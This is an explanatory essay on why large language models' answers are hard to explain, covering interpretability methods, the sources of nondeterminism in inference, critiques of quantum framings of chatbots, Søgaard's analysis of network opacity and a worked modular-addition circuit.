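# Can the answers of large language models be explained, or is there a fundamental barrier?

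## What is known and what is not known when a language model answers

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates, one piece at a time, how the text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Engineers write a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, to improve its predictions. Those numbers, rather than rules written by engineers, determine which words the model picks.

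A person can read every one of these numbers and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Researchers call this opacity, and they disagree about what causes it and whether it will last. Some regard it as a fundamental barrier that no better tool could remove, either because a mathematical proof rules out an explanation or because people can only take in so much information. Others regard it as an engineering limitation that better methods, more computing power or more effort would overcome. Still others deny that anything important remains unexplained.

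### From a prompt to an answer

Given the prompt "He came to the baseball game with a bat and a", the program first cuts the text into tokens, which are strings of characters that may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291.

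For each identifier, the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers learned during training. Loosely speaking, the vector encodes the possible meanings of its token. At this stage, the vector for "bat" reflects both the sports equipment and the animal.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weight for every earlier token and adds in a share of that token's vector based on the weight. Because "baseball" comes earlier in the prompt, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal component here, as Keller and Eisenmann describe. The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately and consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The resulting number is the neuron's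 activation.

After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, if the vocabulary held only "glove", "ball" and "cap", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the results would be about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities would be roughly 67%, 24% and 9%.

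The program must choose one of these tokens as the next piece of the answer. It can always take the most probable one, as Stephen Wolfram does in a demonstration with runnable code. Chatbots usually sample instead. In this example, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "glove" if the number is below 0.67, "ball" if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and "cap" otherwise. It then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one. As SE Gyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, every word of a poem a model writes therefore depends on every word of the request, the words of the poem so far, a small random factor and the exact contents of the network.

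Anyone who has the model's weights (parameters) can inspect each of these steps. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the resulting data to a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron. Yet the numbers "don't add up to an explanation", and they are little help in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt. Someone who knows that neuron 4,012 in some layer had an activation of 0.83 knows what the arithmetic produced, but not what that number contributed to "glove" or whether the answer would have changed without it.

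### Three complaints about the "black box"

This situation is usually called the black box problem. According to *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale popularized the phrase in 2015, and it has since expanded to cover opacity, unpredictability, problems of justification, lack of technical literacy and the size of the calculations. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) cites the view that there is no black box problem, "only black box problems". For language models, at least three complaints need to be distinguished because they have different remedies.

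One complaint is lack of access, a problem that disclosure would solve without new science. A person who uses a chatbot through a website sees only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. The independent blogger James Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, calls this a limit of access and not of the technology, since anyone with the weights can read the internal state layer by layer. Even quite simple software can be kept secret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes a proprietary program that courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases where an institution, such as a bank that turns down a credit card application, could find out the reasons but does not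 share them.

Full disclosure of a model would not be enough to make it understood. Its developers have all its parameters, but they are in much the same position as everyone else when they try to work out how it arrived at an answer. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) argues that opacity is always relative to a person and what that person needs to know, and that for many people parameter values are the wrong kind of information to make a system transparent. Similarly, researchers have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s, Henry notes, but they still argue about what it does and why.

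The remaining complaint is the lack of a reason that a person could accept. Müller argues that an applicant who asks a bank "why?" wants a justification as well as a cause. An engineer might trace a refusal to the applicant's postcode, which would fully explain the output but give the applicant no good reason to accept it. A bank might also justify a refusal by pointing to the applicant's debts, without anyone knowing whether the debts played any part in the computation. A justification can be persuasive without being faithful, which means describing the computation that actually produced the output.

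The dispute over whether there is a fundamental barrier is mostly about a lack of understanding. It also depends on what people would accept as a reason, because a demanding standard makes the barrier look higher.

### The parts that researchers look for

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network. Researchers first studied individual neurons, hoping that each would respond to one recognizable thing, such as words about the military. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated to humans. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by having unrelated features share neurons.

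Researchers therefore often work with features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations across many neurons. To find features, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. Gyges describes the idea as separating the internal state into on/off switches and checking which switches are on for which outputs. Anthropic found a feature in its model Claude that was active when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out an identifiable step of the computation.

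An explanation built from these parts would list the features that were active for the baseball prompt and the circuits that turned them into a high score for "glove".

### What "fundamental" could mean

People who say that language models are fundamentally opaque may be making any of several claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The strictest kind of barrier would be a proof that explanation is impossible. A mathematician defines what counts as an explanation and shows that none exists for a given class of systems. Such a proof is permanent, but it only covers explanations that fit the definition. Müller allows for this possibility with the term "deep opacity", which applies when even experts' best efforts could not remove the opacity. Defining the term does not prove that any system is deeply opaque, however. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*,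 Lillicrap and Kording (2019) thought that understanding a network trained on complex tasks might be impossible, and suggested that researchers start looking for ways to prove it.

Another possibility is that a good explanation exists but takes too much computation to find. Suppose someone wants the smallest group of neurons that accounts for an answer and has no better method than trying every group. With 300 neurons there are 2^300 groups, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. No plausible improvement in hardware would make that search feasible, though a cleverer method or accepting an approximate result might avoid it. Better engineering will reduce the computation needed for only some problems of this kind.

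The explanation may also be too long for a person to take in. Lillicrap and Kording point out that tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, and any short list would leave out much of what a strong player needs. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that perform well across many human tasks to be even harder to compress, because most of what such a network contains comes from a world full of arbitrary detail, such as the facts that balloons are made of rubber or foil, are often held by kids or clowns, and are red in a famous song. Gyges guesses that for some very optimized systems the only correct explanation will be the entire system. This is a barrier for human readers in particular, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that a future superhuman AI might understand what people cannot.

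Finally, the work may not be done yet. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the linguist Christopher Potts (2025) observes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and that they ought to be easier to understand than living things. He argues that since biologists have not given up, AI researchers have no excuse to. He concedes that current approaches may fail but is optimistic that others will succeed. This is the only one of the four claims that describes a purely engineering limitation. The resources an explanation requires and its length are mixed cases, since better methods can reduce both, but perhaps not by enough.

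### One answer or the whole model

The size of the task also depends on what is being explained. A single-answer explanation accounts for one output on one input, such as "glove" after the baseball prompt, while a whole-model explanation covers the model's behaviour on every input. Writers on medical AI already treat the first as a separate problem. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) refers to an "outcome explanation problem", in which users cannot understand the specific reasons behind particular outputs.

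A chess program shows why it matters whether an explanation covers one output or many. Someone may explain a single move by finding that the program had stored the position along with its best reply. That explanation can be complete and faithful, but it doesn't apply to positions the program has not stored. Knowing that the program never looks more than three moves ahead is far more general, because an opponent can use it in any game by preparing a threat that takes four moves to appear.

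An explanation of a single answer from a language model only has to cover one input, which fixes every activation. Much of the network may also be irrelevant to that answer. A proof that no short account of a whole model exists would therefore leave open whether most individual answers have one. An explanation of one answer also can't safely be extended to the whole model. Researchers have found that models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that Quanta Magazine describes as feeling arbitrary, so an accurate explanation of one answer may not hold for a slightly reworded prompt.

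### "We know exactly how it works"

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said in a 2023 briefing to the US president, and later in a statement to the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black box problem. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that a partner at the firm later acknowledged it was not true.

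A more careful argument holds that there was never a black box. Robin Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, wrote on the blog of the computing magazine CACM in 2023 that "we know exactly how deep learning works". Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) give the fullest recent version in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*. They argue that people know the mechanism of these networks because they designed and built them, and also know what the networks are for and which mathematical function they are trained to approximate. Experts understand pendulums and databases well enough without being able to predict everything these will do, and Guest and colleagues say the same is true of networks. They consider talk of mystery "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst", because it helps companies sell their products.

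The training procedure is well understood. It starts from random parameters, has the model predict the next word in a passage, adjusts each parameter to make the right word slightly more likely, and repeats this trillions of times. Lillicrap and Kording write that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and they think knowing this recipe is more useful to an engineer than having the finished weights. But they add that nobody they know feels able to say how the finished network tells a cat from a dog.

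In a reply to Guest and colleagues, the programmer Alon Zakai, who blogs as kripken (2026), separates what is known from what is not using three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical or mathematical parts that carry out the algorithm. For a neural network, people know the problem and the parts but not the algorithm, because training rewards correct outputs without specifying how the network produces them. A network trained on chess games might memorize positions, count the value of the pieces or calculate several moves ahead. Which of these it does is an ordinary factual question, but the answer is not in the training code.

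This also answers the comparison to pendulums, because the complaint is about more than failed predictions. A person could know that a network calculates three moves ahead and still be unable to predict its next move. Guest and colleagues, whom kripken quotes, also ask why, if we understand one unit of a network, we would not understand many hundreds or thousands. He answers that physicists knew how single particles behave long before they developed statistical mechanics to explain large collections of them. A single unit can also do much less than a network. One artificial neuron cannot identify the legal moves in chess, whereas a large enough network running in a loop can in principle carry out any algorithm.

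Building a system does not guarantee this kind of understanding either. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, the IBM engineers who built Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could have stated what every number in it meant. Nobody can do that for a language model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) explains the difference by saying that networks "aren't built; they're grown".

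Hill's second point is harder to dismiss. She asks why anyone would expect a network that recognizes dogs to contain a part for "wet nose" when people themselves may not know which features they use. If networks sort the world in ways that match no human concept, the search for readable parts will fail however good the tools are. But that would be an argument for a lasting barrier, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that we already understand the system. The evidence from chess is mildly encouraging. According to kripken, networks that learned the game often compute things that human players would recognize, including the values of the pieces and whether the queen is open to capture.

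## Whether quantum processes make the answers opaque

Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and other very small things, is a reasonable place to look for a lasting barrier to explaining a language model's answers, because it includes events that nobody can fully explain. A physicist can calculate that a radioactive atom has a 50% chance of decaying within an hour, but on the standard reading of the theory nothing determines whether it will. If a model's choice of a word depended on an event like this, there would be no reason for the choice for an interpretability tool to find.

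The chips that run language models rely on quantum effects, which govern how transistors conduct electricity, but engineers design these chips so that each circuit settles reliably on a 0 or a 1. Barring a rare hardware fault, a chip that adds the same two numbers always gets the same total. A language model's computation consists of such operations, so it repeats exactly if the input, the random numbers for sampling and the order of operations stay the same. Chatbots often answer the same question differently, and some researchers describe language models with the mathematics of quantum mechanics, but these facts give only superficial support to the idea that quantum processes make the answers opaque.

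### Why the same question gets different answers

Much of the variation in a model's answers comes from sampling, which normally uses random numbers calculated by a pseudorandom number generator. The generator starts from a number called the seed and calculates a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so anyone who records the seed can repeat the draws.

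Users can also switch sampling off by setting the "temperature" to 0, which makes the program take the highest-scoring token every time (greedy decoding). This should produce identical answers to the same prompt, but on most services the answers still vary.

The cause is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240, so the order of the additions changes the total. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

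Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, disputes a popular explanation of why the order varies in language models. The explanation is that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, split their work among many cores that finish in an unpredictable sequence. But the calculation that produces a token normally has no step where the order depends on which core finishes first, and a GPU that multiplies the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

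To save time, a server groups requests from many users into batches, and the size of these batches varies. When the batch is small, the software may split one long sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals, while in a large batch each core can do a whole sum alone. These two methods add the numbers in different orders, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is, which the user has no way of knowing.

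To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab switched to software that adds the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

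*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digit can change the token only when the top two scores are close. But one changed token can change the rest of the answer, because every later token depends on it. The paper describes the cause as "not stochastic, but numerical".

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The results were almost the same in every setting when the models stored each number in 32 bits, but varied substantially with BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits. Storing more digits or fixing the order of a sum would not remove randomness caused by quantum events.

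Removing the variation slows the software somewhat. In a test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, and Thinking Machines Lab's best repeatable version took 42. Other developers have since adopted the approach. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how LMSYS built it into SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

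### Why repeatability does not help

Suppose a company installs this software and records every seed. Its model will then give the same birthplace for Feynman every time, but nobody will know any more about how the network connects Feynman with Queens, which features were active or which circuits raised the score. Randomness therefore can't be the cause of the opacity, because the opacity remains when the randomness is removed.

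An answer can involve chance and still have a good explanation. In the baseball example, anyone who knows the random number knows why the program chose "ball" over "glove". The hard question is why the model gave "glove" a probability of 67%, and the model calculates that probability before the program draws any number. Even if a service took its random numbers from a quantum device, the device would affect only the draw.

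The eight answers that said "New York City" are a similar case. The model scored the two continuations almost equally, and rounding determined which one it chose. An engineer who had kept a record of the batch could confirm this by running it again, but would still need to explain why the scores were so close.

### Quantum mathematics as a description

The mathematics of quantum mechanics can be useful for describing things that are not quantum systems. Laine (2025), in *The Quantum LLM*, applies it to the way language models represent meaning. In this framework, the phrase "a feeling of profound sadness" is a mixture of the tokens "sadness", "melancholy", "grief" and "despair" in different amounts. Physicists call such a mixture a superposition. (Interpretability researchers use the same word for features that share neurons, but their hypothesis has nothing to do with quantum physics.)

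Laine also turns each real number in a model's vectors into a complex number, which has a phase, or angle, as well as a size. The phase might record whether "bank" means a financial institution or the edge of a river. Meaning then moves through the network according to an equation based on Schrödinger's, which describes how quantum systems change over time. Laine gives words a "semantic charge", which could be positive for "happy" and negative for "sad".

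Laine writes, "we do not claim LLMs are inherently quantum mechanical systems," and acknowledges that the models compute with ordinary real numbers. Laine concedes that the simplest version of the equation leaves out attention and the nonlinear functions inside neurons, both of which the models depend on.

The framework could still be useful if it predicted something about language models that other methods miss. Laine suggests writing prompts that would make meanings reinforce or cancel each other like waves, but admits that this interference is difficult to measure directly. The phases are a particular problem because Laine adds them to a model that has none. An explanation based on them would not be faithful unless someone showed what they correspond to in the model's computation.

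In a follow-up, *Quantum LLMs Using Quantum Computing to Analyze and Process Semantic Information* (2025), Laine uses quantum circuits to estimate how close two pieces of text are in meaning. The circuits start from vectors that a conventional model, Google's Sentence Transformer, already calculated. This demonstrates a use for quantum hardware but doesn't show how language models work. A quantum computer could compare two lists of house prices in much the same way, and that would not be evidence that the housing market is a quantum system.

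### A Bell test for chatbots

Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*. They gave ChatGPT and Google's Gemini a version of the Bell test, which physicists use to show that pairs of particles behave in ways that a certain kind of classical theory cannot reproduce.

The usual form of the test is known as CHSH, after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Two experimenters who are far apart each receive one particle from a pair. The first chooses between two measurements, a and a', and the second chooses between b and b'. Every result is either +1 or −1. The experimenters multiply the two results from each pair and average the products for each combination of measurements. The average for a and b is E(a,b), and the full score is:

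S = E(a,b) + E(a,b') + E(a',b) − E(a',b')

Suppose each particle carries instructions that fix its result for either measurement, whatever the other experimenter measures. If the letters now stand for the results in those instructions, each pair contributes a(b + b') + a'(b − b') to the score. Since b and b' are each +1 or −1, one bracket is 0 and the other is +2 or −2. Each pair therefore contributes +2 or −2, and the average over many pairs can't be more than 2. Quantum mechanics allows S to reach 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments with particles have found values above 2.

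This argument assumes that neither result depends on the other experimenter's choice. Without that assumption, a very simple classical device can beat the limit. The following lookup table gives both answers after seeing both settings:

| Settings | First answer | Second answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| a, b' | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| a', b | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| a', b' | +1 | −1 | −1 |

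The table's score is 1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4, which is higher than quantum mechanics allows. The score is this high because the second answer for b' depends on whether the first setting is a or a'. Someone could write this table on paper, so a score above 2 is evidence of quantum physics only if the experiment has ruled out this kind of dependence.

Aerts and colleagues did not rule it out. They asked the models to choose which of four sentences was a good example of "The Animal Acts". In one test, the sentences paired a horse or a bear with "growls" or "whinnies". Other tests replaced the animals with a tiger and a cat, or the actions with "snorts" and "meows". Horse, tiger, growls and snorts counted as +1, and the other words as −1.

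In a conversation with the researchers, ChatGPT picked "The Horse Whinnies", "The Horse Snorts", "The Tiger Growls" and "The Cat Meows", and explained that the animals really make these sounds. The products are −1, +1, +1 and +1. The paper puts the minus sign in front of the first product, which only changes the labels, so the score is 4. ChatGPT's answers work just like the lookup table, with animals and sounds in place of letters.

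The researchers also collected 81 sets of answers from each model for each of two prompts, to match an earlier experiment in which 81 people had scored 2.42. When the prompt encouraged imaginative answers, ChatGPT scored 2.25 and Gemini 2.12. With a neutral prompt, ChatGPT scored 3.09 and Gemini 4. The last two scores are above 2.83, so a pair of separated quantum particles could not have produced them either.

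Each prompt contained all four tests, so the models could see every option before they answered. Even within a single test, they chose the animal and the sound together. With the neutral prompt, ChatGPT chose the horse over the bear 53% of the time when the sounds were "growls" and "whinnies", but 84% of the time when they were "snorts" and "meows". This makes sense because bears are known for growling and not for meowing.

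It also undermines the test. Dzhafarov and Kujala (2012), in *On selective influences, marginal selectivity, and Bell/CHSH inequalities*, had already warned psychologists about this. They argue that satisfying the CHSH limit is informative only if a given choice on one side occurs equally often whatever the options on the other side, a condition they call marginal selectivity. If that condition fails, or the score exceeds 2, the reason may simply be that at least one response depends on both sets of options.

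Aerts and colleagues use the word entanglement because words behave differently in combination than they do alone. They distinguish physical location from "semantic context" and don't say that chatbots contain entangled particles. They also argue that classical probability can't account for the answers. That is true if a classical account means one fixed set of probabilities for how the model would choose within all four pairs of words. But ordinary probability theory can describe the data if each of the four tests has its own probabilities, which is natural when each test asks a different question. They nevertheless conclude that the models' code is "structurally quantum and not classical", which doesn't follow from the scores, as the lookup table shows.

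The paper's other evidence comes from counting words. Gemini wrote a Winnie-the-Pooh story of 2,861 words, 822 of them distinct. The researchers listed these words from most to least common and gave each an "energy" that increases down the list. They tried to predict the counts with two formulas from physics. The Bose–Einstein formula describes quantum particles that tend to gather in the same state, while the Maxwell–Boltzmann formula describes classical gases. The word "the" appeared 98 times, whereas the Bose–Einstein formula predicted 103 and the Maxwell–Boltzmann formula 23.

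A formula's better fit to a curve doesn't show what process produced the curve. With the values that fit this story, the Bose–Einstein formula gives a count for each common word of roughly 235 divided by the sum of the word's energy and 1.3. Linguists have long used similar curves, known as Zipf's law and the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, without reference to quantum particles. Aerts and colleagues discuss both laws and believe that their formula offers a deeper reason for the pattern. However, they find the same pattern in stories by human authors, and they expected it in Gemini's story because the model learned from human writing. The pattern therefore can't explain why the chatbot is opaque.

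Aerts and colleagues give the familiar explanation that nobody knows how the models work because training, not human programmers, produced the code.

### Models that do run on quantum computers

Researchers are also developing machine learning models for quantum computers, and the worry about quantum randomness is justified for these models. A quantum neural network encodes its input in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. It changes their state through a series of adjustable operations and then measures them to get an answer. Training tunes these operations, much as it tunes the weights of an ordinary network. The outcome of each measurement is random, and the state of the qubits determines only the probability of each outcome.

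Pira and Ferrie (2024), in *On the Interpretability of Quantum Neural Networks*, studied how this affects a popular explanation method called LIME. To explain one output, LIME creates many slightly different versions of the input, records how the model labels each of them, and fits a much simpler model to those labels. The simpler model serves as the explanation because it shows which properties of the input push the label one way or the other.

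A small quantum network was trained to tell two kinds of iris apart using two measurements of each flower. For a flower that clearly belonged to one group, LIME gave the same explanation each time. For a flower near the boundary, every run gave a different explanation. About half the time the interpretation was reversed, and about half the time LIME's simple model predicted the opposite of the network's label.

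Pira and Ferrie conclude that some inputs do not have an explanation of the usual kind. They define a region of indecision that contains every input x for which

|P(f(x) = 1) − ½| < ε

P(f(x) = 1) is the probability that the network gives x the label 1, and ε is a small number that sets how far this probability can be from 50% for x to be in the region. If ε is 0.05, the region contains every input with a probability between 45% and 55%. Their method, Q-LIME, finds the part of this region near a given input by running LIME many times and collecting the boundaries of the resulting simple models. The middle half of those boundaries forms a band. If the input lies inside this band, Q-LIME's only explanation is that the network labelled it at random.

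This is a fundamental barrier in a narrow sense. Someone can repeat an ordinary network's random choices by reusing the seed, but nobody can set a seed for a quantum measurement. Pira and Ferrie simulated the quantum network with software, so their experiment did not involve this kind of randomness. It shows how LIME behaves when labels are random, whatever the source.

The barrier also applies only to individual labels. Someone can still ask why the network gave a particular flower a probability close to 50%, and Pira and Ferrie accept that a higher-level explanation may be possible. Repeating the measurement and taking a majority vote also makes the label more predictable. If one label has a probability of 60%, a vote over 1,001 runs will almost always choose it. If the probability is 50.1%, a vote over a million runs will still choose the wrong label about 2% of the time. More runs narrow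 the band of inputs whose labels are unpredictable, but an input at exactly 50% will always get a random label.

Gil-Fuster, Naujoks and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunities and limitations of explaining quantum machine learning*, write that quantum models have all the limitations of classical black boxes. People need to know which parts of the input led to a prediction, and whether the model reached the right answer for the wrong reasons. Quantum models also have some problems of their own.

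The most serious problem concerns the steps between input and output. Mechanistic interpretability depends on being able to copy any activation in an ordinary language model without disturbing the calculation. In a quantum model, reading out an intermediate state destroys the computation. Researchers could instead calculate the state on a classical computer, but its description grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Describing 6 qubits takes a table of 64 by 64 numbers, and for 50 qubits the table would have about 10^30 entries, too many for people to read.

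Limited precision also makes quantum models hard to explain. A quantum model's output is usually an average over many measurements, and each extra digit of accuracy requires about 100 times as many. Many explanation methods measure how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Gil-Fuster and colleagues point out that researchers can't distinguish an extremely small change from zero.

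However, some features of quantum models make them easier to explain. The operations on the qubits are linear, and linear models are relatively simple to explain. The models' outputs also change smoothly with the input, so similar inputs should get similar explanations, which is not guaranteed for ordinary networks. Gil-Fuster and colleagues see a chance to design quantum models that people can understand from the start, before strong but opaque ones become established.

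They tested several explanation methods on a 6-qubit model that sorted artificial data into four classes. They had built the data so that three of the six input values mattered for each class, but the explanations suggested that the model was using only two of them. No method was best on every measure. One of their two new methods traces the output back through the quantum state. It needs the full table of numbers, so it becomes impractical as the number of qubits grows. They warn against drawing general conclusions from such a simple task.

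According to Gil-Fuster and colleagues, quantum models had yet to outperform classical ones on any practical learning problem. If someone builds a large language model on a quantum computer, it could be harder to explain than today's models, because some of its outputs would depend on chance and nobody could inspect its intermediate states directly. Today's language models have neither problem and are still opaque, so their opacity must come from the networks themselves.

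## Which properties of trained networks make them opaque

If the opacity comes from the networks themselves, one or more of their ordinary properties must cause it, and the remedy depends on which. For instance, some engineers have built networks whose parameters can take only two values. This would make the networks easier to understand only if the opacity came from the continuous range of values that parameters take in ordinary networks.

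*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) examines five properties that people have blamed for making these networks opaque. The networks are large, continuous and nonlinear. They are also instrumental, meaning that many of their internal numbers have no defined meaning, and incremental, meaning that training adjusts the parameters slightly after each small batch of examples.

### Søgaard's test

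Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it produces its outputs from its inputs, and training-opaque if they can't say how the training data led to its parameters. He compares the corresponding explanations to two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis. The doctor could point to a patch on an X-ray that looks like a tumour, or say that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

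Søgaard looks for the cause of each kind of opacity by adding one of the five properties to a model that everyone agrees is easy to understand, then asking whether the model has become opaque. He starts with small decision trees, which are sets of nested if-else questions, and small Naive Bayes classifiers, which combine simple probabilities such as how often the word "good" appears in positive reviews.

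Continuity does not make a model opaque, because Naive Bayes also calculates with continuous probabilities. Nonlinearity does not either, because decision trees are nonlinear. ReLU, the nonlinear function in many networks, applies one rule below a threshold and another above it, like a simple tax system. Søgaard joins two such functions and gets a rule that is easy to state: the result is x for inputs up to 15, 4x + 3 for inputs between 15 and 30, and 12x + 19 above that. Instrumentality does not make a model opaque because people routinely use combined quantities. Mass is volume multiplied by density, and a decision tree that uses mass is no harder to follow than one that uses volume.

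Søgaard accepts that nobody can follow thousands of these functions at once, but attributes this to size, which does pass the test. In his example, a 50-word film review contains four positive words and two negative ones, and a reader can see that the four outweigh the two. As reviews get longer, more words count towards the verdict, eventually more than anyone can hold in short-term memory. A Naive Bayes classifier with a billion parameters is therefore inference-opaque, but it is not training-opaque, because anyone can check a given parameter by counting words in the training data.

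Søgaard attributes training-opacity to incrementality. The final parameters of a network usually depend on the order of the training examples, so even a network with two parameters is training-opaque if nobody recorded that order. But incrementality has no effect on inference-opacity. Suppose someone set a network's parameters at random and happened to get an exact copy of a trained network. The copy would have no training history, but it would be just as inference-opaque as the original.

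The test relies on intuitions about which models are easy to understand. It also adds one property at a time, so it could miss a combination of properties that makes even a small model opaque. Søgaard replies that he has found no small, inference-opaque model in the literature, and he offers the empirical hypothesis that none exists. He does not say what size counts as small, which makes the hypothesis hard to test.

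### How far explanation can reduce each kind

If size causes inference-opacity, the remedy is a shorter description. Søgaard compares this to summarizing *The Lord of the Rings* on one page and then on half a page: each cut makes the summary quicker to read and leaves out more of the book. He suggests choosing the approximation of a network that minimizes

(difference from the network's outputs) + λ × (number of nonzero parameters in the approximation)

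where λ sets how much brevity is worth. Some methods can remove 19 out of every 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000 left. Søgaard is more encouraged by experiments in which a much smaller model learned to imitate a large one.

However, this formula compares only outputs, and a small model could match a large one's outputs by a different method. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore distinguishes matching outputs from a stricter kind of faithfulness, in which the steps of the explanation match the steps inside the network. An imitation that fails this stricter test may be useful for predicting what the network will do, but it does not explain why.

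Søgaard is less hopeful about training-opacity. He compares explaining how training produced a network to explaining how someone became who they are, which would take a complete record of their life. He estimates that a summary of training a network with n parameters on m batches of data must cover at least m × n² interactions, or 10^18 if n and m are both a million. Researchers could instead try to predict the finished network from a few dozen characteristics of the data, but they would lose the step-by-step history. Even so, a developer can in principle store everything that happened to a network during training, which nobody can do for a person.

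### Grown, not built

Ayonrinde and Jaburi attribute opacity to the fact that networks are grown and not built. Their explanation is compatible with Søgaard's, which is that networks are too large for people to understand by reading their parameters. Because networks are grown, nobody has a shorter description to give people instead.

The software in a modern airliner is also too long for anyone to hold in mind, but its engineers can summarize how it works. For a trained network, researchers have to discover such a summary, and they don't know in advance whether a good one exists.

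Mechanistic interpretability depends on the assumption that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalize, meaning when they handle examples they did not see in training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture and accept that networks may also memorize answers or rely on collections of faulty shortcuts. The best evidence about the conjecture comes from networks simple enough that researchers have tried to explain them completely.

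### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, which here means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after dividing by 113. Hours on a clock add the same way, with 12 in place of 113, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network saw only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs during training but learned to answer almost all the others correctly, so it can't just have memorized the answers.

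The network has roughly 226,000 parameters, far too many to understand by reading them. Nanda and colleagues found that it places each number on a circle and represents it by the cosine and sine of its angle. To add two numbers at angles A and B, it uses the standard rules for adding angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and about −0.87, and those of 90° are 0 and 1. The first rule gives (0.5 × 0) − (−0.87 × 1) = 0.87, and the second gives (−0.87 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1 o'clock.

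The network then scores every possible answer. For an answer at angle C, the score is

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

The score is highest when C equals A + B. In the clock example, it is 1 for the answer 1, about 0.87 for 2, 0 for 4, and −1 for 7, which is opposite 1 on the clock.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours about 0.998. The network widens this small gap by adding up the scores from five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, while a wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one circle scores lower on others.

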